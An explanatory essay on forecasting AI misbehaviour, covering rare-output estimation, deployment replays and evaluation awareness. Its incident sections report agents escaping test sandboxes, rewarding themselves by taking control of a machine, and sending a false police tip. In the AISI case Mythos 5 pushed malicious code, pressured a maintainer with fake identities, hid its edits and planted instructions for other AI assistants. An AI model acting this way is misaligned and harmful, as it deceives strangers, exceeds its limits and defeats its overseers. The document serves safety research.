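Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating what share of random inputs would make a model choose a particular token. The models always chose the most probable next token, and the shares were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The methods could run the model only 65,536 times, too few to expect even one example by random sampling. Wu and Hilton measured the true shares by running the model more than four billion times.

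One approach is *importance sampling*, which means drawing the inputs likely to produce a rare output more often than they would normally occur, then correcting the estimate for this. Suppose the output occurs only if three words in the input each take a particular value, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000. Its probability is then one in a billion. If we draw each of those words 100 times more often, the output appears once in 1,000 runs, or about 66 times in 65,536. We then count each appearance as a millionth (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100), which brings the estimate back to one in a billion. Wu and Hilton used the model's weights to calculate which words make the rare output more likely, and therefore which to draw more often.

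The other approach estimates how often a rare output occurs without needing to find an input that produces it. It records the model's internal activity just before the output for 65,536 ordinary inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. If the parts are also independent, any first part could occur with any second part. The method therefore recombines them into over four billion artificial records and counts how many would lead to the rare output.

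Importance sampling gave better estimates, and both approaches beat plain sampling. But importance sampling fails when the inputs that cause the rare output are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function. Treating the function as random gives an estimate of how often a chosen result occurs, even though nobody can find an input that produces it.

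The experiments used models with at most four layers, inputs made of independently chosen tokens, and outputs one token long. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs the search for inputs often finds none, so the estimate is zero. It also finds that the recombining method tends to overestimate rare events, because two parts can be uncorrelated without being independent. Its own method divides the path to a rare output into stages that are each common enough to measure. If one input in ten gets part of the way to the output, one in ten of those gets further, and so on for nine stages, the probability is one in a billion.

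### Replaying real conversations

A developer can also take the test inputs from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations without identifying details, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about the tools it had used. The share of replies with each kind was the forecast. After the release, the researchers measured the same shares in real conversations.

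When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the replays predicted the direction of the change correctly 84 percent of the time. For forbidden content alone, predictions from the replays were right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for predictions from a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The rates forecast from the replays were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

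The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results. The largest error was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases in 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Overall, the replays did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it, partly because many rates hardly changed. Of the eleven rates that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the replays gave the better forecast for eight.

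Williams and colleagues traced the largest errors mainly to differences between the software they used for the replays and the software behind ChatGPT. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so changes in what users asked mattered less. But the rate of a misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions during that time.

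Tests are still unlikely to catch very rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a million replays would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. The chance of seeing it is about 10 percent, yet a billion conversations would contain about 100 cases.

Agents are harder to replay because the new model may open a different file or send a different request from the one in the original record. Connecting it to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the systems' responses, using the original record, a copy of the code from the time, and read-only access to some online services. A judge model that tried to identify the real record chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Without those aids, it chose the simulated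 one only 11.6 percent of the time. Replayed conversations also look less like tests to the model, which matters if models behave differently when they recognise a test.

### Agents that got out of their tests

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well two models, one of them an unreleased research model, could exploit software flaws. It had switched off the safeguards that its public products use, and it ran the agents in an environment meant to have no internet connection. The agents got out through a service that supplied them with software packages, then looked for solutions to their test tasks on Hugging Face.

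Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. Hugging Face published it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side.

Anthropic then searched its records of 141,006 test runs and found that six had led to three incidents in which a Claude model got into a real organisation's systems (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is about one run in 23,500. A random check of 10,000 of these runs would have missed all six about two times out of three.

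Even this rate is a poor basis for forecasts. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so they were hardly independent, and the search missed a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces all four incidents to tests by one outside partner. The partner's misconfigured software connected the model to the internet, although the model's instructions said that it was in a simulation. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious. Anthropic predicted that such conduct was "unlikely to arise in ordinary use", where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack.

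Milder cases of a different sort followed a month later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) gives the example of Claude Haiku 4.5 sending a police department a tip about a homicide, in which it claimed to have seen someone who matched the description. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the conduct much less serious than the earlier break-ins, so the report doesn't refute its forecast, but the forecast didn't cover this conduct either.

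### Could anybody have foreseen it?

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face break-in to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The test included impossible tasks, and the agents kept working on them for a long time and left messages that drew other agents away from their own tasks. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, OpenAI and the head of Hugging Face both called the event unprecedented.

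Others think it followed from how the companies built and ran their systems. In *Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?*, the programmer mortoray (2026) lists four things a company chooses: the training data, the behaviour it rewards, the model's tools and internet access, and its settings. A company that trains a model to find security flaws and gives it the means to use them should expect it to do so. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), the computer scientist Marija Slavkovik compared the companies to someone who takes an untrainable dog to a playground on a weak leash, then blames the dog for being wild.

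Much of the evidence for this second view comes from OpenAI's own account. In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes in the same package service, and by the end of the month some had used it to reach the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service. The company shut the service down and fixed the weaknesses it knew of. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and within two days agents had found another way out.

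Training had also rewarded this kind of behaviour. One agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the site had no setting for it. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this kind of probing had become more common as training went on.

The two views are partly about different predictions. Before July, nobody could have predicted which flaw the agents would find or which company they would break into. But someone who knew about the May notes could have predicted that persistent agents with impossible tasks would look for a way out. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Important warnings are easier to pick out afterwards,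 and we don't know how many similar warnings were followed by no incident. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Mortoray goes too far in treating foreseeable harm as proof that the companies intended it, because people can carelessly risk a harm they foresee without wanting it to happen.

Learned logic was part of the cause, because no programmer told the agents to leave notes or break into a company. But the agents got out through flaws in ordinary software written by people, who hadn't foreseen those flaws either.

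A model's failure rate also depends on the instructions and software used with it. In a later test, the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI added the instructions and software from its public products. A test without safeguards therefore doesn't measure the failure rate that customers will see, but it can show what might happen if the safeguards fail.

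### How good does prediction have to be?

The AI researcher Andrew Ng thinks people can make AI safe enough without predicting it perfectly. According to InternetUA's *Чи вийде ШІ з-під людського контролю* (2026), Ng compared AI to aviation on a podcast in August 2026. Nobody can control an aeroplane perfectly because of the wind. Early aeroplanes crashed and killed people, but engineers learned from the accidents and flying became very safe. Ng accepts that AI has already done some harm, and expects developers to improve their controls as they gradually extend what it can do.

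The comparison is right about exact prediction, since an engineer needs to know only how strong gusts can get and what the wings can bear, not when each gust will come. But an aircraft flies within a tested *envelope*, a stated range of speeds, heights and loads. Test pilots extend it in small steps, and airline pilots stay inside it. Engineers can set these bounds because a few measurable quantities describe most of what affects a wing. No such short list covers everything people may ask of a language model. Unlike an aeroplane, a model can also look for gaps in the limits set for it, as the agents in OpenAI's test did.

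Developers can still restrict the files an agent may open, the sites it may reach and the money it may spend, then relax the limits as its record improves. How good that record must be depends on the harm a failure could do. A bank might accept a chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours once in 3,000 answers, but not an agent that empties an account that often. A new model also needs a new record, as a new type of aircraft does, and Williams and colleagues' data cover four releases in about eight months.

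Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by flying alone would take about three billion hours without a crash, so engineers instead combine the failure rates of separate parts. If either of two pumps can do the job and each fails independently once in 100,000 flights, both will fail on the same flight about once in 10 billion. OpenAI now recommends something similar for agents, with several independent controls for each danger. But multiplying failure rates works only if the controls fail independently. Two independent monitors that each miss one attack in 1,000 would together miss one in a million, but if they are copies of the same model, an attack that gets past one will probably get past the other.

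## Does a model that recognises a test escape prediction?

Tests and monitors help predict a model's behaviour only if it behaves much the same when nobody is checking, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Philosophers have long discussed a more extreme case, in which a system reacts to the prediction itself.

### Doing the opposite

Someone could program a lamp to do the opposite of any forecast, "on" or "off", that they type in. Every forecast they typed in would be false, even though the lamp is deterministic and anyone can read its two-line program. This is the *paradox of predictability*. Michael Scriven described a human version in 1965, a person who wants above all to prove predictions wrong. Donald MacKay had argued a few years earlier that even if the brain is deterministic, a correct forecast of someone's choice may become false once they believe it, because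 believing it changes the brain that the forecast describes.

Someone who knows the lamp's program and sees "on" typed in can write "off" on a piece of paper and be right every time, because the written prediction isn't fed into the lamp. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2010), Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers distinguish predictors outside a system from those who are part of it. If the world is deterministic, an outsider who doesn't affect the system can in principle predict what it will do, but a predictor whose forecast feeds back into the system may have no correct forecast to give.

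Scriven thought keeping a forecast secret would not help the predictor, because a person with the same information and computing power could work out the forecast and then defy it. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that the predictor and the person cannot both finish their calculations, because the predictor has to work through the person's calculation, which includes the predictor's own, and so on. Turing's program D copies its predictor in the same way, so the predictor must either get D wrong or never finish. But if the predictor has a faster computer, the person has to act before they can work out the forecast.

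An announced forecast can also be right if it is a probability. Suppose a radio station announces the probability q of a traffic jam, some drivers then avoid the road, and the true chance of a jam becomes

0.9 − 0.8q

If the station announces 0.9, the chance falls to 0.18, and if it announces 0.1, the chance is 0.82. The station needs a number that is still correct after drivers hear it, called a *fixed point*. To find it, the station solves q = 0.9 − 0.8q, which gives 0.5, and announces that.

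A fixed point exists if the true chance changes without jumps as the announced chance changes. The true chance can't be below the announced one when the station announces 0, or above it when the station announces 1, so the two must be equal at some announcement from 0 to 1. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani published this argument in 1954. Herbert Simon published it separately the same year and applied it to election forecasts.

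The lamp can break this condition. Suppose it receives the forecast probability that it will be on, and turns on if that number is below 0.5 and off otherwise. The true probability then drops from 1 to 0 when the forecast reaches 0.5, so no forecast is correct. If the lamp reads the number with a small random error, the drop becomes a steep slope, and some forecast near 0.5 is correct. That forecast is of little use, though, because the lamp is then about as likely to be on as off.

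### A milder case

A language model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, but it usually doesn't know what its testers have forecast. An agent might read a published forecast on the web, but it would also need a tendency to act against it, and its developers could keep the forecast private. Recognising a test depends on the model's input and weights, like everything else the model does, so Laplace's demon could foresee it. It creates a sampling problem for people who rely on tests, because the model may behave differently when it recognises one.

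Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10 percent of the runs it treats as real, but in only 1 percent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, the testers will measure a rate of 2.8 percent (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10), and the rate in real use will be more than three times as high.

Handwritten software can do the same. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests from signs such as a steering wheel that hardly moved, and ran the pollution controls properly only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers noticed the difference when they measured exhaust on the road, and others later found the switch in the software that changed how the controls ran. If training produces similar behaviour in a language model, there may be no such switch to find.

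### How well models recognise tests

Joe Needham and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Each model estimated how likely each prompt or transcript was to come from a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on the same pairwise measure as the forecasts of misconduct, on which guessing would score 0.5. A human comparison group scored 0.92. Models and people did better with transcripts of agents than with ordinary chats.

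Unlike those models, a model in a real test isn't asked whether it is being tested, and it may recognise the test without writing that down. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to replace it and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle, and in the transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, its reasoning never mentioned a test. But their natural language autoencoder, which turns the model's internal activity into text, produced the description "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

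To find out how common this was, Anthropic took 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and had another model grade the description at each token. A transcript counted as showing awareness if even one description referred to a test. Anthropic reports signs of awareness in 16 percent of transcripts from a test of whether the model would do something destructive while coding, although the model never mentioned a test in them. The figure was 26 percent for SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming skill, and under 1 percent for real conversations on claude.ai.

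Each transcript gives the method 50 chances to make a mistake, so if one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, about 5 percent of transcripts would count as aware. The low figure for real conversations suggests that mistakes are rarer than that, at least in ordinary chats. In a separate sample of 50 real coding sessions, the method flagged two, both about designing tests, so the subject of a conversation can trigger a flag.

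Since nobody can check such descriptions directly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect whether the model recognises a test. Making a test more realistic reduced the signs of awareness. Directly strengthening the model's internal representation of being tested increased them, and weakening it reduced them. This is good evidence that the descriptions reflect something relevant, but not that every flagged transcript involved awareness.

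### Weakening the recognition

A model may recognise a test without behaving any differently. Researchers can check whether recognition matters by interfering with it and seeing if the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and published the results in September 2025 in the system card, the report that accompanies a new model. The researchers compared the model's activity on texts that looked like tests with its activity on texts that looked like real use, much as others have done to find the vector for flattery. They then suppressed the difference while the model took safety tests.

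Misconduct increased in some of the tests, so part of the model's good behaviour had depended on recognising them as tests. It still generally behaved better than earlier models, which suggests that recognition didn't explain all of the improvement. The experiment is hard to interpret exactly because the suppressed pattern may also represent related concepts, such as fiction or suspicion of a trick, and a model that is less suspicious in general might behave worse for that reason.

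A smaller experiment with Opus 4.6 shows more clearly how an unstated assumption can determine an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked the model for a random odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, so someone who read only its output would not have known what the answer depended on. The researchers then took the description of the model's activity at the end of that line, changed "reward" to "penalty", and altered the activity to match, as they had done with the rabbit rhyme. Odd answers became much more common.

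### The attack on a real project

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks and find a hidden piece of data, the "flag". AISI had left the models' internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, as was standard in its cyber tests. On 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped the tests within an hour.

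UK AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 searched the code-hosting site GitHub for projects that seemed to fit the theme of the exercise. It submitted malicious code to a real project, then created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When somebody challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

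AISI partly blames its own set-up. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it look as though no permitted solution existed. In others, the model had everything it needed to solve the task as intended but still went outside its limits. AISI also had not told the models not to deceive strangers. It says it was unclear that models trained to behave well would need that instruction. By leaving it out, AISI implicitly predicted that the models would not deceive strangers, and this prediction was wrong.

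Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs in which this happened. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that the company considered the conduct severe overreach and dishonesty.

### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5's reasoning had described the people it was targeting as "personas" invented for the exercise. If it attacked only because of that mistake, correcting the mistake should stop it from attacking. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

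An agent's record can grow too long for the model to take in, so software replaces it with a summary from time to time. The researchers summarised the original run up to the point just before the model submitted the malicious code, and removed words like "persona". They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise and that the model was on the live internet. They let the model continue from each version of the summary for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the responses of GitHub and other services. Separately, they asked the model about the situation.

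With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in every run, including all 25 with the full 16 clarifications. Only an explicit instruction reduced the attacks, to 3 of 25 runs when the summary also had a section headed DO NOT ATTACK.

So the model's answers were a poor guide to its actions, but running a copy predicted them very well. A bank that wants to know whether its agent would move money without permission should give a copy the opportunity in a simulation, and not rely on asking. Other models showed the same mismatch between answers and actions. Of the seven in the main comparison, only Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. The other six often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The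 size of the mismatch depends on the question, though, and it was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

Mythos 5 gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers' projects contain one. Another was the date, 2026, which was correct. In some answers, the reason was that a responsible test would never require an attack on a real stranger, so the maintainer had to be part of the test. This reasoning assumes that the test required the attack.

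All the bad reasons the researchers recorded favoured the conclusion that let the attack continue. As the attack went on in the 25 runs with every clarification, the model also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated, although in 18 of those runs another model judged that the new evidence pointed the other way. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", and suspect that training rewarded reasoning that let the model complete a task, whether or not the reasoning was sound. They acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect, since they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

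If they are right, the chain of thought becomes less useful for prediction. In one of Anthropic's own tests, its monitor would probably have missed a similar attack by Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made the attack look acceptable.

### Newer models

The replays all started from one run, so Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and examined the reasons the models wrote when they stopped before doing so.

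| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
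| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but it supports different forecasts for each. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of difficulties such as being unable to open an account, so it might go further where opening one is easier. The score for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because most of its runs reached the length limit before they were due to end.

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they also mentioned much more often that they might be in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether they would behave as intended. Mythos 5's chain of thought raised this possibility in only 2 percent of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it gave that answer 45 percent of the time. It may have recognised more tests than it mentioned, or the question may have given it the idea. In the replays,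 too, models that showed this kind of recognition usually did not attack.

Either better training or better recognition of tests would produce the figures in the table. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute it to training. The experiment with Sonnet 4.5 suggests that weakening the newer models' representation of being tested and rerunning the 100 challenges could help answer the question.

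### From the tests to real use

A model's reasoning can treat a situation as a test in two ways, which distort the results in opposite directions. If it treats the people in the scenario as simulated, the model may attack more readily than it would in real use, and the test will exaggerate the danger. If it identifies the scenario as a check on the model's conduct, the model may behave better than it otherwise would, and the test will hide the danger.

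Models also mistake real situations for simulations. Mythos 5 took a real maintainer to be simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that its models treated 0.76 percent of the company's own internal work as a simulation. The researchers therefore recommend counting an attack as important evidence of a fault in the model even if the model had called its victims simulated.

The July attack shows that Mythos 5 can do this to real people, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. The rate was nine runs out of 43, or 21 percent, but all the runs were hacking exercises with the filters off, some had faulty instructions, and some agents used what earlier ones had left behind. AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

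Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, so the rule of three puts its rate in challenges like these below about 1 percent. Suppose, to invent a figure, that it recognised nine in ten of them as alignment tests. Then only 30 runs would show what it does when it doesn't recognise one, and the limit for such cases would be about 10 percent. (Even that is generous, because the 300 runs were 100 scenarios repeated three times.)

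More realistic tests, such as replays of real conversations, would help, but realism is getting harder to achieve. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated in 24 percent of the simulated challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 89 percent. The results were in fact fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays because they could not tell what its behaviour there would show about a real case.
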